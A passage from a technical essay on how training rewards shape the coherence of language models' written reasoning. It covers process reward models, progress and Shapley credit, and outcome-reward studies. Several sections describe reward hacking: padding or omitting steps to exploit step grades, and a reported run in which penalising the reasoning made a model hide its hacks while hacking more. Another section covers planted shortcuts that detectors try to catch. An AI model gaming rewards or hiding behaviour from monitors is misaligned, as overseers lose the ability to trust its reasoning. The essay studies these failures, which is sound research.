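| Wrong product, plus four idle remarks | 7.61 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Step 4 left out, 5,460 stated in step 5 | 3.55 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

If the step grades are summed, four remarks add far more to the score than the correct multiplication does, and the padded wrong solution scores higher than the concise right one. Taking the mean still rewards padding a little. Taking the product removes that incentive but creates an incentive to leave steps out, since each extra step with a grade below 1 lowers the score. Omitting the multiplication step raises the product of the grades from 0.58 to 0.62, as long as the PRM does not mark down step 5 for using a figure that no earlier step derived. Scoring by the product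 can therefore encourage the omissions that make a chain incoherent.

Here, neither padding a solution nor omitting steps changes its lowest grade. *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) applies this minimum to reinforcement learning with a method called PURE, which defines the value of a point in the solution as the lowest grade still to come. In the padded wrong solution, adding up the grades would credit step 1 with 7.61, but PURE credits it with 0.10 because the wrong product comes later.

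Cheng and colleagues report that training with summed grades collapsed almost from the start. Training with the minimum grade matched the reasoning performance of outcome rewards in about 30% as many training steps. The best results came from combining PRM grades with outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems, which reduced the remaining exploitation of the PRM.

The minimum is a form of sparse credit, since only the worst step determines the score. In the sound solution, step 3 could slip from 0.95 to 0.81 without lowering the solution's score, because step 2 already scores 0.80. Below 0.80, step 3 would become the worst step and training would start to correct it. The rule therefore lets a step drift only as far as the lowest score among the other steps, at least for faults that the PRM can recognise. It also penalises sound steps for a later mistake. Steps 1 to 3 of the wrong solution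 all receive step 4's score of 0.10, and only comparison with other solutions can show that they were not at fault.

### Rewarding progress

A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem, so some researchers reward each step for the progress it makes. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) defines progress as the change in the chance of success after a step, known as the advantage. To measure it, a different model, the prover, tries to finish the solution from before and after the step.

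The choice of prover affects which steps earn credit. If the prover succeeds from every step or fails from every step, no step makes progress, so none earns credit. Between these extremes, a prover weaker than the model can give credit to routine steps that are necessary but have little influence on the model's success. The model rarely miscalculates, so the correct product in step 4 has an advantage of only 0.008. If the prover multiplied correctly only 60% of the time, and its chances of success after right and wrong products were the same as the model's, the same step would earn 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32.

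The prover's progress over a whole solution adds up to R minus a constant, as in shaping. Setlur and colleagues avoid complete cancellation by adding each step's progress only to that step's own credit. They report accuracy gains of more than 6% and a five- to sixfold improvement in sample efficiency over training on an outcome reward model. But the number "5,460" helps the prover whether or not the model has derived it, so progress does not reward the derivation itself.

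Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, measure progress by the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, y:

v = log [ p(y | text after the step) / p(y | text before it) ]

In the five-step example, the chances of success give step 2 a score of log(0.80 / 0.30) = 0.98, step 5 a score of log(1 / 0.80) = 0.22 and the other steps zero. The total, 1.20, is log(1 / 0.30), so idle remarks add nothing to it. By Bayes' rule, v is also the logarithm of the hindsight ratio ρ. Liu and colleagues use this to estimate v from the tokens' probabilities with and without the answer in the prompt.

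Liu and colleagues first used the score to choose tokens while a model was writing, without any training. On the 2024 AIME, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 40.8% to 56.7%, and its solutions became more than 15% shorter on average. Because the answer is unknown while the model is writing, they used a prompt that said the model had been given the answer but left the space for it blank. They found that the scores depended very little on what the prompt gave as the answer, even when it was random. This makes the method practical, but it also means that the score cannot mainly measure progress towards the answer. The score may instead favour the direct style of someone who already knows where the solution is going.

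Scores were high at important calculations and logical connectives, and low at stock phrases and repetition. For training, Liu and colleagues turned progress into a reward that needs no separate checker. One part of the resulting update gives more weight to later tokens, whereas GRPO-λ gives more weight to earlier ones. Like other progress rewards, their reward has no term for whether a step follows from the steps before it.

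### DeepSeek's two positions

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO, reported in *DeepSeekMath* that the method did better with step grades than with outcome rewards. But for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the company relied on outcome rewards for reasoning and listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

It gave three reasons. General reasoning has no clearly defined steps. Steps are also hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, the model being trained can learn to exploit a PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process. The company still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but judged the benefits too small to justify the added computation and complexity in large-scale training.

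DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. The company argued that a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning, and that a proof often has no final number to check. Its verifier reads a whole proof, describes any problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier rewarded only for the score could invent the problems it describes, so a second check, called meta-verification, tests whether they are real. The proof-writing model also assesses its own work and earns part of its reward for assessing it accurately.

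The resulting model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. With a lot of computation per problem, it also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

This approach avoids two of the R1 paper's objections to PRMs. The verifier does not need to divide a proof into steps, and the writer receives one score for the whole proof, so padding alone does not raise the score. The reward is still sparse, but an error in any step can lower it. How often a reward arrives is therefore a separate choice from what it depends on, and a single grade for a whole proof can reflect drift that many progress rewards would miss.

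The third objection still applies because the writer can learn to exploit the verifier. DeepSeek improved the verifier as the proofs became harder to judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that when a model and its evaluator develop together, they may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

### When the grade reaches the written reasoning

A model can respond to a grade on its written steps by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Google gave an example in October 2026 alongside the release of Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning during a training run.

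Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The analysis covered a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the written reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

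The 61% figure overstates how many hacks went silent. If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking-related terms must therefore have come from the model discussing the remaining hacks more briefly or in different words. Anyone searching for those terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

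Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A PRM grades steps for correctness rather than penalising shortcuts, but it can create the same pressure. If the sentence "I will guess 2,540 and work backwards" gets a low grade, the model can earn a better one by still guessing but leaving the sentence out. The remaining steps may then be valid and coherent without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

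## The coherence of reasoning trained on final answers alone

Outcome rewards provide the clearest test of drift because they grade only the final answer. In mathematics, chains with right answers usually contain fewer detected errors after training than before, but on puzzles that a model can solve without useful written steps, the chain often becomes vaguer or stops affecting the answer while accuracy rises. Outcome rewards also do not keep a chain readable or in one language. The evidence is imperfect because programs can check reasoning steps only in narrow domains. Separately, small error rates compound over long chains, and a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

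### How researchers measure a chain

One method is to list possible errors and look for each. Samineni and colleagues use four categories: false premises, false rules, arithmetic mistakes and badly formatted answers. Skipping a necessary step counts as a false rule. In one of their examples, a solution finds that Alice paid $54,000 for 3,600 acorns, then gives a price of $15 each without showing the division. The solution counts as faulty even though its answer is right. The same rule could catch a sum-of-cubes solution that leaves out step 4.

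The grader must still decide which steps are necessary, and people disagree about this. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a collection of science explanations that two research groups annotated. Only one group treated "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step.

Most studies use a language model as the judge. Samineni and colleagues tested theirs, GPT-4o, on 200 labelled solutions and found it 57.8% accurate. Half of the solutions were free of errors, so a judge that always reported "no errors" would have scored 50%. Part of the shortfall came from format errors, which tend to disappear when the judge translates a solution into formal logic. Samineni and colleagues also instructed the judge not to flag an error when in doubt, which makes chains look more coherent than they are.

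A lenient judge usually makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge passes 95% of sound chains and 60% of flawed ones. If training raises the true share of sound chains from 50% to 90%, the measured share rises only from 77.5% to 91.5%. A judge biased toward the style of trained models is more dangerous, because it could show an improvement where none occurred.

Programs can check reasoning steps exactly in some artificial tasks. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid and chains that record a search by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. Each line adds a cell to the list or marks one as explored, and gives both distances. A program can replay the search and find any line that breaks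 the rules. However, this only tests whether the chain is a correct A* search, so a sensible search of another kind would fail.

Researchers can also delete or corrupt part of a chain. Yu and colleagues cut it short after each token and define its causal importance as:

causal importance = (1 / T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A score near zero means that the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the chain. The score measures faithfulness rather than coherence, so a sound chain can score near zero if the question is easy, and a muddled chain can score highly if the model relies on it.

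Their second measure, sufficiency, comes closer to coherence. They remove the final answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the question and once without. The chain is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. A sum-of-cubes chain that consists only of "apply the identity and simplify" should fail, because without the question the model has no numbers to use. But a chain that states 5,460 without deriving it would pass, and so would one that uses 5,640 and leads the model to 2,360 both times. Yu and colleagues describe the measure as permissive, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

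### Fewer detected errors in mathematics

Samineni and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on 7,500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They then sampled up to 16 responses to each test problem and looked for reasoning errors in those with the right final answer. They counted a problem as coherent if at least one of these responses had no detected errors.

On problems that only the trained model solved, its coherence was about 85%, compared with 0% for the original model. The original model's score was 0% by definition, because it had no right answers to examine. The comparison is fairer on problems that both models solved, and the trained model did better on those too, reaching up to 96%. But a problem counts if even one of 16 solutions is clean, so these figures do not measure how often a typical chain is sound. Samineni and colleagues caution that better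 local coherence does not establish that a whole solution is valid.

In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) scored coherence separately from other qualities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with CoVRL, whose reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after writing a chain. Three language models then rated the chains for 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the range across the three judges.

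| Criterion | Score before training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2.55–2.76 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Validity | 2.69–2.82 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Coherence | 3.16–3.83 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Utility | 2.48–2.90 | 0.15–0.37 |

Coherence improved least, though it also started highest. Each judge scored every chain eight times, and its average varied by only a few hundredths of a point. That variation doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 100 questions, so a gain of 0.04 may be due to chance. The judges also scored chains with wrong answers, and the model's accuracy on the full test rose from 36.7% to 46.5%, so some of the improvement may come from having more right answers rather than better reasoning behind them. For about half the chains, the model saw the answer before it wrote the reasoning, so the method is not pure outcome training.

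### Counting only sound solutions

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids mixing right and wrong answers. It responds to an argument that RLVR teaches models nothing new. That argument rests on pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. With enough attempts, an untrained model often catches up with the trained one, but more attempts also mean more chances to get the answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

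Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. If D of G sampled solutions pass both tests, it is:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Replacing D with the number of right answers gives ordinary pass@K. Suppose 20 of 1,000 solutions have the right answer, but only two of those 20 also have sound reasoning. With K = 100, pass@K is 88% and CoT-Pass@K is 19%.

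Wen, Liu and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with DAPO. On ordinary pass@K, the original model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. On CoT-Pass@K, for which an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more reliable because the problems appeared after the original model's training data was collected. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

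The judge is the main weakness of this study, although Wen, Liu and colleagues manually checked its verdicts on some of the hardest problems. If the judge sometimes accepted flawed chains, the original model would have gained most at high K, so the true gap would be larger than measured. But the judge had learned from a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, so the trained model's style may have been easier for it to follow.

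### Why sound chains should become more common

Wen, Liu and colleagues also explain why outcome rewards should favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with a sound chain, Q the chance that a sound chain gives the right answer, and Q′ the chance that a flawed one does. With a large group of answers, GRPO's average credits are:

sound chain: (1 − p)(Q − Q′) / σ

flawed chain: −p(Q − Q′) / σ

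Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from σ, the first line is the earlier formula for a step's advantage, applied to a whole chain. If sound chains succeed more often than flawed ones, Q − Q′ is positive and training makes sound chains more common.

The argument treats all flawed chains alike, which can hide a successful shortcut. In this invented example, 42% of attempts succeed. The last column shows the average credit before division by σ.

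| Kind of chain | Share of attempts | Chance of a right answer | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 0.90 | +0.48 |
| Flawed shortcut | 20% | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| Bad guess | 60% | 0.07 | −0.35 |

Flawed chains succeed 30% of the time overall, so the condition holds and the first update favours sound reasoning. But the shortcut receives more credit than the sound chain. As bad guesses disappear, the remaining flawed chains are mostly shortcuts, and eventually they succeed more often than sound ones, after which training favours the shortcut. Wen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning. If a flaw never affects the answer, as when the model states 5,460 without deriving it, Q and Q′ can be equal, in which case the average credit is zero.

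In one GRPO training run that rewarded only final answers, the share of correct solutions to training problems that had sound reasoning rose from the start. Performance on new problems improved within 20 training steps. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO could do little to correct those flaws because it provides no training signal when every answer in the group sampled for a problem is right.

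Other studies also find that the improvement is uneven. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded chains that reached the right answer on a scale from 0 to 5. Early in training, quality rose on problems that the model could learn. On problems it failed to learn, the quality of these chains often stayed low, and training only on the learnable problems did not help.

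Grading the steps does not remove the problem either. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared mixtures of process and outcome rewards in small models. The mixture with the most valid chains gave 90% of the weight to process rewards, but its validity score was only 0.60.

### When the answer does not need the chain

Yu and colleagues found a decline in causal importance, which may seem to contradict the results from mathematics. Their 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers, and many involved logic or manipulating symbols and grids. After RLVR, sufficiency had fallen in 17 tasks. In 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before writing the chain.

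Writing a chain improved accuracy on some tasks and reduced it on others. Yu and colleagues trained a second version of the 3-billion-parameter model to answer without a chain. On tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency had ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure ended high, the version that wrote a chain was 18 points more accurate.

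On geometry problems, the trained model calculated slopes, wrote equations for lines and found where they crossed, and both measures improved. On a task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, it gave more right answers, but its chain shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. Outcome rewards seem to preserve the steps only when the model needs them to reach the answer.

The chains a model writes before training also matter. Tasks with high sufficiency before training tended to have high sufficiency afterwards (rank correlation 0.62). Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures were near zero and fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's explanations, with the final answers removed. They then trained it with ordinary outcome rewards. The approximate results were as follows.

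| Explanations | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both measures rose further during reinforcement learning, so the same reward that had let poor chains deteriorate improved chains that started out better. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to 50–63% with the larger sets. The explanations may have taught the model new ways to solve the puzzles, which would have made its chains more useful as well as clearer. Yu and colleagues also obtained clearer chains by rewarding causal importance or sufficiency directly.

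### Answers settled in advance

A chain can look sound even when the model already knows what it will answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, created this situation on purpose by giving models shortcuts in three ways:

- The prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer.
- The answer appeared as the number of the question, and the model learned during training to copy it.
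- The training program accepted any multiple of 5 as well as the right answer.

They classified a chain as a shortcut if its answer passed with the shortcut in place and failed once they removed it. They then measured the model's confidence in its answer after each step. Confidence was typically high from the beginning in shortcut chains, but rose gradually in the others.

Their detector uses the entropy of the model's answer at each point, so it doesn't need the right answer. They compared it with GPT-4o, which read the text for signs of a shortcut. The table shows F1 scores for a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. F1 combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of alarms that were correct.

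| Shortcut | GPT-4o reading the chain | Confidence detector |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's answer | 0.641 | 0.732 |
| Answer as question number | 0.622 | 0.904 |
| Multiples of 5 accepted | 0.602 | 0.906 |

Because the shortcuts were planted, this experiment tests whether they can be detected and doesn't measure how often ordinary outcome training produces such chains. High confidence at the start is weak evidence of a fault on its own, because a model that recognises the answer at once may still write coherent and valid steps. The results do show that a reader who sees only the text can miss a shortcut, much as Google's graders could when a penalty made a model mention fewer of its hacks.

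### Mixed languages and unreadable chains

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no human-written chains to imitate, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and often mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the underlying model's multilingual training text.

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable, conversational examples. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, followed by more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. The R1 paper, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reports that the language reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance. Either mixing languages helped the model a little, or the extra reward interfered with learning to answer correctly.

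Outcome rewards can also push a reasoning chain towards a language the user did not choose. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) tracked models during GRPO training in several languages. As training progressed, their reasoning reverted to the language that dominated their original training data, and performance in languages with little data fell severely.

A chain that mixes languages can still be coherent. If step 4 derived 5,460 in Chinese and step 5 used it in English, no premise would be missing. The mixing mainly affects readers, who may be unable to check the steps, and automatic judges that handle some languages better than others.

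### Reasoning in hidden states

COCONUT is one method for training a model to reason without writing words. It feeds the model's internal state back in as its next input, so the intermediate steps are lists of numbers. Training starts with written steps and replaces them one at a time with these internal states. COCONUT uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but it is a useful comparison because it gradually removes supervision of the written steps while continuing to train on the answer.

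Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested what happens to the reasoning along the way. They used ProsQA, a task that describes a network of connections and asks which of two items can be reached from a starting point. They made a small edit to each of 405 questions so that the right answer switched to the other item. A model that follows the required path should switch its answer too. Counterfactual responsiveness is the share of originally right answers that switch to the new right answer after the edit.

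In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% over ten rounds of training, while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The product of the two, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly both before and after the edit, halved from 51% to 26%. A model trained to write its reasoning in words had a responsiveness of 72.5%.

Late in training, the model answered 96.8% of questions correctly after an edit that kept the same answer, but only 20.9% after one that changed it, so general confusion about edited questions does not explain the fall. Replacing the hidden states with random noise also affected its answers less and less. When Jin and colleagues delayed the stage at which the fall appeared, the fall came later too. Supervising the hidden steps directly made the model more responsive later in training.

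On GSM8K problems with two answer choices, the model became less sensitive over training to having its hidden states replaced, as it had on ProsQA. But when it had to produce the number itself, its sensitivity rose and stayed high. This agrees with the results from Yu and colleagues, since a model can more easily use shortcuts to choose between two options than to calculate a number.

### Do the steps mean what they appear to say?

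Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University argues that people should not read these chains as reasoning. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that intermediate tokens improve accuracy, but they dispute that the text shows how the model reached its answer or leads to that answer by logical steps. They suggest that the tokens may instead help the model fit its output to correct solutions.

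Their best-known example is the "aha" moment that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero's reasoning. A person says "aha" after a sudden change of mind. When a language model produces the word, they argue, the only change is that the text contains one more token. They also criticise the effort to stop R1 from mixing languages, an effort they attribute to treating the tokens as thoughts that people should be able to read.

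The main evidence comes from maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, who trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch. Models trained only on correct A* searches still produced invalid searches before many of their correct solutions. Models trained on searches from different mazes, which were unrelated to the problem, performed about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further training with GRPO raised accuracy but did not consistently make the searches more valid, and sometimes made them less valid.

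These results show that a chain does not have to be relevant to be useful, but they come from an unusual setting. The models were trained only on mazes and learned the form of their chains by imitation. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text in which later statements follow from earlier ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues assume that this training makes sound chains more likely to reach the correct answer, and their AIME results are the strongest evidence against extending the maze findings to mathematics. Kambhampati's group could answer that the AIME evidence depends on a model judge, since no formal standard exists for correct reasoning in ordinary language. But Samineni and colleagues, who belong to the same group, used the same kind of judge to find their improvement.

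Another reply comes from the limits of the models. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a transformer performs a fixed number of operations for each token, so it cannot carry out arbitrarily long calculations before it writes its first word. Written steps let it store a partial result and continue from there. On a sufficiently hard problem, some of the work must therefore pass through the chain, though not necessarily in a form that people would understand.

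The experiments with restarts also support this. Bogdan and colleagues found that replacing a plan or an expression of doubt often changed the final answer. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of research from their criticism because it studies how tokens help the model, not what they tell the reader. The remaining disagreement is about how far a token's function for the model overlaps with its meaning for the reader. The two can overlap completely in a calculation such as 3 × 91 × 20 = 5,460, where one can check by changing the number, but no comparable check exists for "aha" or "wait".

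### How errors add up in long chains

Even without drift, a longer chain has more opportunities to fail. If each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that all of 100 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% raises that chance to about 0.90.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | Length at which success falls to 50% |
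|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | almost never | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting a model's error rate by a factor of ten lets it handle tasks about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

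Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. Models still failed as the task grew longer, partly because they became more likely to make mistakes when the text already contained their own earlier errors. This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, also appeared in larger models. Letting the model reason before it responded reduced the effect and allowed it to complete much longer tasks in a single turn.

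Suppose self-conditioning raises a model's error rate from 1% per step to 5% after its first mistake. The chance of 100 perfect steps is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the average number of errors rises from 1.0 to about 2.5. Chains that contain any error average nearly four instead of 1.6, so a model that might have repaired one mistake has several to find.

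Self-correction, by contrast, lowers the effective error rate. If the model catches and repairs nine in ten errors, a 1% error rate per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to about 90%. The simple formula therefore underestimates how often models that check their work succeed. Self-correction also explains why a longer chain can be worthwhile when the added steps are checks.

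However, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the length of their models' chains had little to do with how much computation a maze required. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, chains that grew longer during training tended to gain causal importance and sufficiency.

Length also affects which kinds of drift show up in the reward. If the error rate per step rises from 1% to 2%, the success rate of a five-step solution falls from 95% to 90%, while that of a 100-step solution falls from 37% to 13%. Self-conditioning may also make harmless drift harmful. A false product that the model corrects without saying so does not affect the reward in a five-step solution, but if it stays in the text of a much longer task, it could make later mistakes more likely and so lower the reward.

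## Methods that credit a few steps and constrain the rest

Some training methods credit selected steps and limit changes to the rest. They may train the model to imitate the sound steps before a repaired error, remove steps with no measured effect, reward answers that depend on the written chain, or penalise departures from the starting model. Most of these methods raise accuracy or shorten solutions, and some make models more likely to disclose the hints they follow. None directly requires each step to follow from earlier ones, and few of the studies checked the reasoning as well as the answer. S-trace and PURE are milder versions, since both keep some check on the steps they do not emphasise.

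### Repairing the first error

A failed solution often contains many sound steps before its first error. InT (intervention training), from Yang and colleagues, keeps those steps and replaces the error. The model receives its failed solution and a correct reference solution, checks its steps against the reference, finds the first mistake and writes a single step to replace it. If a model wrote 3 × 91 × 20 = 5,640 in step 4 of the sum-of-cubes problem and answered 2,360, it would keep steps 1 to 3 and write the correct product, 5,460. The method relies on this comparison being easier than solving the problem from scratch.

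The researchers tested the repairs on 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. The model made 32 new attempts at each problem from several starting points.

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.07% | 29 |
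| After a repair written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a repair written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Repairing an error made success about 22 times as likely as continuing from it, but more than 98% of repaired attempts still failed. Most of the benefit depended on the reference solution, so the model could not reliably find and fix its decisive errors on its own.

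Yang and colleagues collected about 4,500 problems that the model had never solved. They kept the 1,076 for which a repair led to at least one right answer in 32 attempts, and discarded repairs that gave away the final answer. They fine-tuned the model to imitate the original steps up to the error, followed by the repair, and then trained it with 400 steps of ordinary GRPO.

Imitating the original steps constrains the rest of the chain. The researchers expected that without it, the fine-tuned model would write different openings with different errors, making the repair irrelevant. A comparison on 235 problems supports this.

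| Text the model imitated | Problems solved at least once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original steps and repair | 202 | 7.71% |
| Repair only | 162 | 2.87% |
| Original steps, repair and the rest of a successful solution | 111 | 2.31% |

The last row shows that a constraint can also cover too much. The researchers suggest that imitating complete solutions leaves the model less room to explore during later reinforcement learning. Imitating the opening changes the model little, because it wrote that text itself. Repairs were usually under 200 tokens, in solutions averaging nearly 7,000, and the model's entropy stayed close to its original level. Imitating complete reference solutions raised entropy and gave poor results even after reinforcement learning.

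On 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, accuracy rose from 11.68% to 25.62%. But GRPO without the repairs reached 23.46%, so InT added about two percentage points, or less than one problem in 40. InT's lead over GRPO is larger in the published average across all tests, 33.72 against 28.26, but that average includes performance on the training problems. Without them, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0.

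These measurements cover answers and token probabilities, so they do not show whether the trained model's steps became sounder. InT also repairs only failed solutions, so it would never correct a false product whose effect a later error cancelled. If an opening states 5,460 without deriving it and the model accepts that step as correct, training on the opening preserves the missing derivation as a gap in the reasoning.

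### Shapley credit in a three-step solution

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, can also divide the credit for an answer among steps. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives the standard formula for the credit of step t in a solution of T steps:

φₜ = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

Z ranges over every subset of the other steps, |Z| is the number of steps in Z, and f(Z) is the value with only those steps in place. The formula averages the value step t adds across all possible orders of adding the steps. The credits sum to the value with all steps minus the value with none.

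Suppose the model is given some of three steps from the sum-of-cubes problem and works out the rest itself. The steps are the identity for a³ + b³, the product 3 × 91 × 20 = 5,460, and the irrelevant remark that 20 is divisible by 4. The product alone helps a little because it is a clue to the identity. The chances of success below are invented, and the remark never changes them.

| Steps supplied | Chance of success |
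|---|---|
| Neither identity nor product | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.50 |
| Identity | 0.80 |
| Identity and product | 0.80 |

The identity comes before the product in three of the six possible orders, where it adds 0.50, and after it in the other three, where it adds 0.30, so its credit is 0.40. The product adds 0.20 when it comes before the identity and nothing when it comes after, so its credit is 0.10. The remark's credit is zero. The credits sum to 0.50, the total increase from 0.30 to 0.80. The product is a necessary step, but its advantage would have been zero in the order of the written solution. Averaging over orders gives it some credit.

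The product loses that credit if it gives no hint of the identity. The chance of success with the product alone is then 0.30, and the credits become 0.50 for the identity and zero for the product and the remark. A method that removes zero-credit steps would delete both. The reader is better off without the remark, but needs the product to see where the 5,460 in the final subtraction comes from.

The problem is that f lets the model redo missing work. Suppose instead that a set of steps has value 1 if it contains everything the final subtraction needs, and 0 otherwise. The identity and the product would then receive 0.50 each, and the remark would still receive nothing. A shortened chain is more likely to stay coherent under this definition, but someone must judge which steps are needed. Human annotators often disagree about this.

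In *SSVPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) use Shapley credit to train reasoning models. Their method reorders steps to form alternative chains, measures what each step contributes and uses steps with zero credit to shorten solutions. Across seven benchmarks, they report accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and an 18.1% reduction in tokens. These figures measure accuracy and length, so they don't show whether the method removed idle remarks or calculations that a reader needs.

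Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since a 20-step solution has more than a million possible sets of steps. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO)* (Nath, Garakani and colleagues, 2026) gives a related kind of credit to phrases and sentences written by models that learn search and recommendation. It adds this credit through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* proves the same for its Shapley-based rewards. Neither method therefore creates a lasting preference for solutions that show their derivations.

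### Weakening a step inside the model

Deleting a step from the text is an unreliable test of its importance, because the model may write the step again and later steps may repeat its content. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) change the model instead. For each step, they train a temporary copy of the model to be less likely to write that step given the preceding text. A penalty keeps the copy's predictions on other solutions close to the original model's.

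Both versions then receive only the text before the step. The researchers take the answer that the original model would give if it had to stop there, and compare its probability under the two versions:

credit = | ℓ(answer | earlier text) − ℓ′(answer | earlier text) |

Here ℓ and ℓ′ are the answer's average log-probability per token in the original and altered models. A large difference suggests that the work behind the step already influenced the answer. The formula takes the absolute difference, so a step scores equally high whether weakening it lowers or raises the model's confidence in the answer.

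In 50 correct solutions, removing the lowest-scoring steps generally preserved accuracy better than removing steps chosen by attention or entropy, especially when the researchers removed a large share of the steps. Scoring steps this way is too slow to do during training, so the researchers scored 1,000 correct solutions per model, labelled the top 40% of steps as important and trained a second model to predict the labels.

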